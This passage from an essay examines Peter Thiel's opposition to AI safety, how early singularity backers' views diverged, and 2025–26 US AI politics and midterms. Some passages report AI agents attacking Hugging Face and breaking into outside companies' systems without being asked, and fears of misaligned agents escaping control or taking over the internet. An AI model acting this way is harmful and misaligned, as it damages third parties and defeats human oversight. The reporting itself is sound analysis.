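*TechCrunch* also reported in April 2023, on the word of one source, that Founders Fund was buying shares in OpenAI.

While Founders Fund owned part of DeepMind, Thiel's foundation kept giving to the institute that warned about companies like DeepMind. Nobody was seriously proposing to regulate DeepMind then, so his investment needed little protection. He criticized AI safety much more loudly after 2022, when governments began to consider rules for AI. Either fear for his investments or a libertarian objection to regulation could explain that timing.

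Palantir's interests are also less simple than critics suggest. It benefits from loose rules on surveillance, but governments are its main customers. If states signed a treaty to track AI chips and watch researchers, they would need a lot of data analysis, and Palantir would be an obvious company to hire. Thiel opposes such a treaty even though it could bring Palantir a very good contract.

Cesarale and Pasquinelli think Thiel wants Western governments to hand intelligence work to private companies so that they can compete with China, and they call the Antichrist talk "a marketing cover-up" for that plan. Their best evidence is the passage on Echelon, in which Thiel told a conference that the world needs secret intelligence work, barely a year after he had launched Palantir to help with it. The timing is a fair reason to suspect him. But they also say that his Antichrist stands for his business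 competitors, which doesn't fit Thunberg or Yudkowsky, since neither sells anything that Palantir does.

Anthropic is the most surprising name in the table, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and many effective altruists admire it. Founders Fund does have a stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) lists it among five firms that co-led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, as does Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), summarising a later Bloomberg report, puts the investment at $1.25 billion, from a $4.6 billion fund. That is more than a quarter of the fund, but only about a third of one per cent of Anthropic.

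Less than five months later, in Aspen, Thiel accused Anthropic of planning to rig the 2028 election. An investor who cared only about his holdings would have kept quiet. But if Thiel sincerely believes that effective altruism has brainwashed the people who build AI, it is just as odd that his firm invested more than a billion dollars in the company where the movement's influence is probably strongest.

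Other partners may have wanted the deal more than Thiel did, but he was one of three directors of Founders Fund in 2025, any of whom could veto an investment above $10 million. He also invests his own money in the firm's funds. According to Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026), $1.5 billion of its next fund came from senior managers and employees, including Thiel. The likeliest explanation is that he wanted the shares despite disliking Anthropic's politics. The company said in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold annually.

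### Trump, Vance and a dinner in Los Angeles

Thiel's political alliances suggest another motive. The New Republic argues that he uses religion as a weapon and is trying, rather awkwardly, to strengthen his ties with religious nationalists in the Republican Party. It cites the historian Robert Fuller, who found that Americans have identified their enemies with the Antichrist since the country's founding. The targets have included Native Americans, communists, Saddam Hussein and barcodes. Fuller warns that people who see their opponents as wholly evil stop looking for compromises.

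In January 2025 Thiel published an article that greeted Trump's return to power as an "apokálypsis", the Greek word for an unveiling. Unpopular Front pointed out that he followed this alarming language with talk of reconciliation, and said he typically makes a threat and then softens it, like a businessman opening a negotiation.

If Thiel meant the lectures to hold a coalition together, however, he planned them badly. The New Republic also reports that religious conservatives attacked the AI industry at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. One speaker, Geoffrey Miller, called AI developers "betrayers of our species". Thiel would want these people as allies, but that same month he was telling audiences that those who try to stop AI are helping the Antichrist. He has since insulted the pope, although Vance is a Catholic. When Thiel lectured in Rome, the Catholic universities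 initially linked to the event all denied official involvement, National Catholic Reporter reported.

The dates do not suggest that he picked up his views from Trump either. He backed Trump in 2016, seven years before he called anyone in AI safety a Luddite, and his contempt for international bodies is older still. In *The Straussian Moment*, Thiel wrote that Western countries had squandered hundreds of billions of dollars in aid through the World Bank and similar organisations, and that much of it ended up in dictators' Swiss bank accounts. He and Trump's movement dislike many of the same institutions, and this may have made the alliance easy for him.

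The evidence is better for rivalry with the AI safety movement itself. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* describes a private dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, at which Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruists at OpenAI. Thiel told him that Yudkowsky "has programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff", according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which draws on an extract in the *Wall Street Journal*.

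When the board fired Altman soon afterwards, Thiel must have seemed prescient. But Hagey's reporting does not support Thiel's theory. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai interprets the extract as attributing the firing to power struggles within the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, goes through the complaints that Hagey reported. The worst was that Altman told one director, Ilya Sutskever, that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted a third, Helen Toner, to leave the board, though McCauley had not said so. Altman had also claimed that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

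Mowshowitz takes the risks of AI very seriously and has little sympathy for Altman, so he is not a neutral judge. But the staff's actions are also evidence against Thiel's claim about them. Nearly all of them backed Altman, whereas we would expect many to side with the board if Yudkowsky had won over half of them.

Whether Thiel meant what he said matters more to the question of motive than whether he was right. Mowshowitz thinks he probably did mean it. Thiel was talking to a friend in private, almost two years before the San Francisco lectures, and had no audience to impress. But if *TechCrunch* was right about the shares, he had money at stake in OpenAI, so his financial interests may still have influenced what he said.

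### Which motives can we tell apart?

Thiel's wish for speed and his religious fear of a world state, both of which he had written or spoken about by 2007, together explain why he would oppose any proposal for a worldwide halt to AI. They don't explain why he became so angry with this particular group from 2023 on. The rivalry is needed to explain that, because people he had once paid were now influential in companies he cared about, and he thought they were using that influence to slow everything down.

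His financial and political motives are much harder to separate from his convictions. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel has spent thirty years arguing that regulation holds back technology. For most of that time he has also owned companies that regulators could hurt, starting with PayPal, so he would have given nearly the same speeches whether he was acting from sincere libertarian belief or self-interest.

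We might be able to tell these explanations apart in cases where acting on his beliefs would cost Thiel money. A libertarian could fairly cite his attacks on financial surveillance as evidence of sincerity, since a man thinking only of Palantir would have avoided the subject. Christensen thinks that profiting from Palantir contradicts Thiel's warnings. So far Thiel has criticised surveillance while keeping his stake in Palantir, and criticised Anthropic while his firm held shares in it. If he gave up a profitable investment because he feared a world state, we would learn more about his motives than we have from his lectures.

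## Did other early backers of the same causes go the same way?

Thiel was one of several people who funded, founded or promoted the singularity and anti-ageing groups between 2000 and 2015. He says the circle went "from transhumanism to Luddite". If that is true, we would expect most of the others to want to stop technology by now. We would expect them to have turned against AI safety, as he did, if rich technologists in general had done so. Six of them are prominent enough to have left a clear record of what they did then and what they think now.

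Jaan Tallinn, Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom clearly belonged to the circle. Elon Musk's connection was looser. He invested in DeepMind and paid for safety research, but he never organised for transhumanism, and MIRI lists neither him nor Kurzweil among its named donors of $5,000 or more. Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, came later; he was eleven when Thiel first gave to the institute. He belongs here because he won a Thiel Fellowship in 2014 and went on to support both of Thiel's old causes.

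### Tallinn and Buterin

Tallinn is the best comparison with Thiel because the two gave MIRI almost exactly the same amount. Tallinn's fear of AI began before he invested in DeepMind, although Fortune (2020) traces it to that investment. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he read Yudkowsky's essays and emailed him to agree that preparing for machines cleverer than people was "one of the top tasks for humanity". In 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, they talked for four hours in a café near San Francisco, and Tallinn then wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

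Tallinn came to the institute because he was worried, and he still is, while Thiel came with a general interest in neglected technology. According to SCAI's conference profile *Jaan Tallinn*, he co-founded two organisations that study or campaign about existential risk, one at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

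Tallinn now gives far more in this field than Thiel ever did. *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* reports $51 million in grants for that year, more than thirty times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI in a decade. He had promised at least the value of 20,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, at its lowest price of the year, which came to $42 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names him as the funder of a further round, with about $34 million in recommended grants. Roughly a third of that was for projects that aimed, at least in part, at freedom. An applicant's stated aim proves little, but a funder trying to build a one-world state would be unlikely to look for that aim.

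In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under human control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on training, during which people could keep using existing models. His main reason is that AI is now helping to build more AI, a process he said "needs to stop."

Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so he and Thiel's firm both have money in a company whose direction they dislike, for opposite reasons. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's own calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. A moratorium might do that, since the leaders would keep the best models, but it would also end much of the growth that Anthropic's investors are paying for.

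Buterin has given MIRI $5,411,216, over three times as much as Thiel. He has also funded ageing research, giving $2.4 million in 2018 to the SENS Research Foundation, which Thiel had helped to start. But his view of technology is hard to place on either side of Thiel's quarrel with AI safety. In a November 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", short for "acceleration" with a "d" that stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up inventions that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to break into.

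This is partly an answer to the problem in Bostrom's urn. If individuals and small groups can defend themselves against dangerous technology, they have less need of a powerful state to police everybody. But Buterin doubted that this would be enough for superintelligence, and in January 2025 he described a fallback. Makers of large AI systems would fit their hardware with a chip that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. Those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding the signatures. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

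This would give a few institutions control of a great deal of hardware, and Thiel would surely call it part of the one-world state. But Buterin designed it so that those institutions could not use their control selectively, as a tyrant would want to. He said he would favour it only if milder measures, such as making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, looked too weak.

### Musk and Kurzweil

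Musk has been warning about AI since before Thiel began criticizing such warnings. In 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and in January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. That December he helped found OpenAI, partly to keep Google from controlling the technology alone. In March 2023 he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and about two weeks later signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause.

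This could be hypocrisy, or a wish to let a new company catch up. It also follows fairly naturally from the argument Thiel made to *Reason* in 2007, that if dangerous people will build a technology anyway, better people should build it first. Musk seems partly resigned to the danger. When xAI released a new model in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reports that he has since backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development, but he still runs a company that competes with Amodei's.

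Musk never shared the circle's wish for much longer lives. He told Mathias Döpfner in 2022 that very long lives would suffocate society, because most people don't change their minds and new ideas can't take hold until those people die.

Kurzweil has changed least. He helped start the Singularity Summit in 2006, the year after he published *The Singularity Is Near*, and he joined Google in 2012. Since 1999 he has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and he repeated the date in a sequel in 2024. He was still optimistic in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, where he said he expected that by about 2032, people who kept up with medical advances would gain a year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

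Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter. He thought its wording was too vague to apply, and feared that anyone who paused would fall behind companies or countries that did not. He also said that AI would do enormous good in medicine and that people could deal with its dangers in more specific ways. He therefore holds the pro-speed view nearly unchanged, and shares Thiel's main practical objection to a halt. Unlike Thiel, he makes his case without invoking the Antichrist, and he expects far more of AI.

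### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on how long to wait

In September 2025 Thiel called Bostrom a legionnaire of the Antichrist for wanting to stop science. By the following February Bostrom had published a long argument for hurrying to develop superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill him, but he will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

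His simplest calculation counts only people alive now. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

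The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk, by the same reasoning, would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting if safety research steadily lowers the risk. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay in years is

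(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent, and about fifteen and a half years if it starts at 95 per cent. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, a delay is not worth it even when the risk starts at 50 per cent, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer.

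In all three cases where the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Many people would refuse to accept nearly a one in five chance of killing everybody, however high the average life expectancy. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk could instead stand for the share of humanity that dies. By his first calculation, it would then be acceptable to launch even if this were certain to kill 96 per cent of people, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would call that an atrocity, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

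Bostrom makes the model more realistic by discounting distant benefits, allowing for better lives as well as longer ones, and assuming that people dislike risking the years they have. These changes move the dates but seldom produce very long delays. He also argues that a pause does the most good late in development, because researchers can learn more from a nearly finished system than from weaker earlier ones. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build general AI and then perhaps wait some months or a few years before using it fully.

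Tallinn wants to stop AI development earlier than Bostrom does. If AI that is helping to build its successors can escape control during training, a pause before release comes too late. Bostrom's plan also needs someone who is able to wait at the crucial moment, and he admits that the leading company is only a few months ahead. But he also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, armies might take over the work, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Governments might also build a strong apparatus to enforce the halt, after which "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction", a worry much like Thiel's.

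Readers saw Bostrom's paper as a change of sides. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) sums up its message as "we should go for it", with a possible pause at the very end. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom, calls the paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

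But Bostrom had already set out both halves of the problem in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that if all possible future people count, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He added that someone who cares only about people already alive should put more weight on speed, since those people will otherwise die of old age. The new paper works out that second case. When Bostrom posted it online, he warned that other factors matter to an overall verdict, and that the matching analysis for future generations "might never get done".

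Bostrom's theory may therefore be much the same as it was in 2003, but he has chosen to develop the half that favours speed while companies are racing to build the technology. He says in the paper that it does not support any particular policy on its own. Thiel's picture of Bostrom as an enemy of science was already hard to reconcile with "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and is now out of date.

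Yudkowsky went the other way and came to support a ban on developing superintelligence. Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to make humans cleverer first. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, expressed a similar hope on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a superintelligence people could steer might bring "abundance and flourishing".

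### Speed, safety and longer lives

| Person | Early role | Latest position on AI | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Funded the institute and ageing research | 2025–26: opposes global controls; compares AI to the internet | Still wants them |
| Tallinn | Funded the institute from 2009 | December 2026: halt training | Not a cause he is known for |
| Musk | Invested in DeepMind | September 2026: backs slower development while building AI | Thinks very long lives would be bad for society |
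| Buterin | Thiel Fellow in 2014, later a donor to MIRI | January 2025: speed up defensive technology, with a possible pause on AI hardware | Funds ageing research |
| Kurzweil | Helped start the Singularity Summit | October 2025: optimistic | Expects them soon |
| Yudkowsky | Founded the institute | September 2025: ban superintelligence for a long time | Still wants them |
| Bostrom | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | February 2026: move quickly, then perhaps pause briefly | His main reason for speed |

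None of the six followed Thiel. Only Yudkowsky clearly went from wanting to rush AI to wanting to stop it, which is the change Thiel attributes to the whole circle. Tallinn already feared AI before he first donated to the institute, and Kurzweil still doesn't fear it. Bostrom's latest paper is more favourable to developing AI quickly than most of what he wrote in the twenty years before it.

Thiel also expects much less of AI than the other six do, which separates him from Kurzweil almost as much as from Yudkowsky. The others disagree mainly about whether people can control superintelligence and how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits.

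Six people are too few to show what happened to a movement, and these six are an unusual sample. They are famous because they ran companies, gave away fortunes or wrote influential books, and people with strong views on AI are more likely to do such things. The early circle would look much keener on speed if the sample included Max More and Ben Goertzel. More, who founded the Extropy Institute, argued in 2023 against a pause. Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research, published a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. Nobody knows what became of the people who raised their hands at the 2009 Summit to say they feared the singularity would take too long.

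Ranking these people from fast to slow would also be misleading. Buterin wants to speed up some inventions and have a way to stop others. Yudkowsky would ban research on superintelligence and speed up research on human intelligence, while Musk asks for a slowdown but keeps building. Thiel's use of "Luddite" implies that anyone who wants less of one technology wants less of them all, which is true of hardly anyone in the table.

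Wanting people to live longer doesn't reliably predict what someone thinks about AI. Yudkowsky still wants longer lives but has reversed his view on how fast AI should be developed. Kurzweil and Bostrom cite longer lives as a reason to hurry, while Buterin funds ageing research and also plans for an emergency stop to AI. Longer life is a reason to rush AI only for someone who thinks that AI will probably provide it, that nothing else will do so in time, and that the risk of AI killing everyone first is low enough to accept.

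Bostrom argues that it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching general AI if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without it. Most of them could then expect to live through the wait. By that reasoning, funding research against ageing is one of the best options for a donor who wants to slow AI down.

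## Who argues for faster technology now, and what have they won?

Most of the people who publicly argue for speed today are economists, venture capitalists and officials in the second Trump administration who never belonged to the old singularity circle. Several of them have ties to Thiel. They talk mainly about living standards and American power, whereas the extropians were in a hurry because people were dying.

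### Progress studies

In July 2019 Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic* proposing a new academic field called "progress studies". *We need a new science of progress* (2019), Cowen's extract on Marginal Revolution, defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen and Collison complained that scholars studied the subject only in fragments, and that no broad movement had taken up "the deeper goal of speeding it up".

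This is the pro-speed view in a form a university could accept, because a person can want to know why some laboratories discover so much more than others without believing in uploading or a singularity. Collison describes the essay as in some ways a sequel to an article he wrote with the physicist Michael Nielsen, who shared his worry that science was producing less per dollar. Baskin, who interviewed Cowen for the magazine *The Point*, presents it as a response to the technological plateau Cowen described in *The Great Stagnation*.

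Thiel influenced that book, which Cowen dedicated to him and the economist Michael Mandel. But Cowen thought growth had slowed because America had used up its easiest gains, such as free land and the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, while Thiel mostly blamed regulators and a timid culture.

Thiel also funded Cowen's work. When Cowen started Emergent Ventures in 2018 to make quick grants to people with ambitious ideas, the Thiel Foundation provided the first $1 million. This was about three years after Thiel apparently stopped giving to MIRI, and the sum was roughly three-fifths of everything his foundation had given the institute. When the pandemic began, Cowen and Collison used Emergent Ventures to run Fast Grants, which promised scientists working on Covid-19 a decision within 48 hours and gave out more than $50 million. Fast Grants showed in practice, on a small scale,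 that some of the delay in science is unnecessary.

Otherwise the field has mostly produced writing. Collison lists the magazine *Works in Progress* and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy among the responses to the essay. The field's members disagree about AI, but unlike Thiel, neither Cowen nor Jason Crawford, one of its main organisers, bases his case on the Antichrist. Cowen argued in 2023 against halting AI, on the grounds that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, while Crawford treats safety as a part of progress that people have to work for like any other.

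### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a much more forceful case four years later. Fortune (2023) called his 5,000-word essay "a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism" and noted that he spent much of it attacking his opponents.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) starts from the claim that societies "grow or die". It argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can last as a source because rich countries are losing population and resources have limits. Without growth, it argues, people fight over what already exists, as Thiel also argued in 2011. Andreessen adds a moral argument based on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent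 of the value they create. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

That figure can't support such a strong claim. Nordhaus estimated an average for American business over about half a century, and we can't tell from an average whether a particular technology will hurt people who never bought it, which is what people who worry about AI fear. The claim also leaves less room for donors like the Thiel of 2007, who looked for good causes that no market would pay for.

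Parts of the old transhumanism survive in the manifesto. Andreessen cites Kurzweil's theory that technological advances speed up further advances, and lists Kurzweil among his "patron saints". He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". His examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, whereas an extropian would have said the same about ageing. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he recommends a technical education and practical skills. His hopes for humanity are mostly that it will grow, to 50 billion people and eventually many more on other planets.

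Andreessen and Thiel have long disagreed about stagnation. In a 2013 debate at a Milken Institute conference, Andreessen took the optimistic side. By April 2020 he had moved some way towards Thiel's view, and in his essay "It's Time to Build" he asked what had happened to supersonic aircraft and flying cars. In the manifesto he names stagnation as an enemy and counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people about technology. Another enemy is the "Universal and Homogeneous State" that the philosopher Alexandre Kojève expected at the end of history, which sounds very like Thiel's one-world state.

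But Andreessen fears this state for the ordinary libertarian reasons, and says his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He mentions religion mainly as one of the things rich societies have room for. His list of patron saints omits Thiel but includes Virginia Postrel, who criticised Thiel's account of progress, and the anonymous founder of "effective accelerationism", an online movement whose name is a parody of "effective altruism".

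Thiel mentioned Andreessen in the San Francisco lectures, but accounts of what he said conflict. Citing tapes given to the *Guardian*, Michaelson lists Andreessen, Thunberg and Yudkowsky in *Arc* magazine among Thiel's candidates for lesser antichrists. But in the excerpts the *Guardian* printed, Thiel says that Andreessen is not the Antichrist, and jokes that the Antichrist is popular. The excerpts are the better evidence, and Andreessen would have been a very strange choice because he advocates unlimited technology.

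### Thiel's associates in office

Thiel has no government post himself, but people who worked with him have held several that matter for technology.

| Person | Connection with Thiel | Post |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Worked at Mithril Capital, which Thiel co-founded; Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign | Vice president |
| David Sacks | Wrote a book with him in the 1990s; senior executive at PayPal | Trump's adviser on AI |
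| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel's investment office | Director of the White House science office |
| Jim O'Neill | Helped to run the Thiel Foundation; later led SENS Research Foundation | Deputy health secretary, June 2025 to early 2026 |

Kratsios sounds the most like Thiel. In April 2025 he told an audience in Austin that American progress had slowed since the 1970s because the country had chosen to burden its builders with rules. Within two months Trump had ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and the aviation regulator to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. Reactors and fast aircraft were two of Thiel's favourite examples of what had gone wrong, so the orders brought the stagnation thesis from his *National Review* essay close to being government policy.

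O'Neill is the one link between this government and the old hope of defeating ageing. In a 2014 speech to ageing researchers, he proposed that regulators approve drugs once they are shown to be safe and let people use them before anyone has proved they work. Thiel has since said something very similar to the *Harvard Salient*. O'Neill did not stay in the job long enough to put his proposal into practice.

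Vance says that a talk Thiel gave at Yale in 2011 changed the direction of his life, and that Thiel introduced him to Girard's ideas. In May 2025 Vance used Thiel's 2007 argument about China when he asked Ross Douthat what would happen if America paused AI and China did not. But in the same interview he said the Church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. Thiel therefore has some reason to fear that Vance is too close to the pope, and that fear shows how little control he has over a man whose career he helped to make.

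These connections can be overstated. An official who once worked for Thiel may have taken the job because he already agreed with him. Trump also received plenty of similar advice from others, including Andreessen, whose former partner Sriram Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI. And the administration has not consistently wanted faster science. For 2026 it asked Congress to more than halve the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. Cowen and Collison had wanted to learn how to fund science better, which is a different project from deregulating it.

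### What the federal government gave them

Vance set out the new policy in Paris in February 2025, at a summit that had grown out of a British meeting on AI safety. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He cited jobs, industry and keeping America ahead. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", a position Thiel shares.

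At home, Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in his first week. The White House AI plan that followed in July was titled "Winning the Race". The reason to hurry was now to beat a rival, and these documents hardly mention the idea that people might live much longer as a result.

The administration held to this position in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the voluntary one-page agreement that six companies signed at the White House. It calls for four kinds of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and supervision by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks treated it as settling the matter, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start".

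On the same day, Basu reports, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Bostrom and Yudkowsky had for years used "superintelligence" to describe a machine that might kill everyone. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also refused such cooperation that week, although he and President Xi discussed guardrails in November.

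### What the states did

Advocates of faster technology have had much less success in stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That December, Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Three large states have passed AI safety laws anyway. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent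 audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer can comply by writing down its safety practices, following them and reporting what goes wrong. The laws are far from creating a one-world state. Because each state has written its own rules, they are evidence that pressure to regulate AI can spread power out as well as concentrate it. Companies do have a fair complaint about the cost and legal work of following several sets of rules at once.

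### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Leaders of the companies building AI then began to support a slowdown themselves. Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a researcher named Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both rivals quickly supported Amodei.

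Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. I. J. Good predicted this in 1965, and the Singularity Institute once hoped to bring it about. The second is that in July OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

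Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify it. Thiel would presumably object most to the last step, but Amodei is proposing talks between rivals and also wants to keep restricting exports to China.

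Amodei is not a Luddite in the ordinary sense. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This is the old transhumanist argument that people die when technology is delayed, and he makes it with more feeling than anyone in the White House. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Bostrom agrees that a delay is most useful late in development.

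In November Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to set "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and to govern the pace of the most advanced models. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". A limit on self-improvement would also hold back the leading companies, which have the best AI for the task, so there is less reason than usual to suspect them of wanting rules to protect their lead.

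Trump blamed the alarm on "very negative forces" that were exaggerating the danger, The Times of Israel reports. Amodei's call has not yet produced a binding limit, but it has made one of the pro-speed side's best arguments harder to use. For years, advocates of speed could say that the people who wanted to slow AI down did not understand it or had never built anything. They can't easily say that about the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

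### Voters and the midterms

Most of the public does not want faster AI development either. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. By contrast, about 30 per cent of the people in the room at the 2009 Singularity Summit worried most that the singularity would come too late.

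In August 2025, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to prepare for the November 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such groups aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

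A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei had given the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

The two sides opposed each other in June, in a Democratic primary for a seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former Palantir employee, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

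Spending then slowed. By late October, Sledge calculated, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". Leading the Future's largest outlay on a close race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

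Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve close races that had a result by the morning after the election.

These figures make the defeat look bigger than it was for AI in particular. About $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The rest was AI money from both networks, one of which wanted more regulation. Stan adds that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so a bad year for Republicans probably explains a good part of the defeat. Voters who object to a data centre may be thinking about their electricity bills and have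 no opinion about superintelligence.

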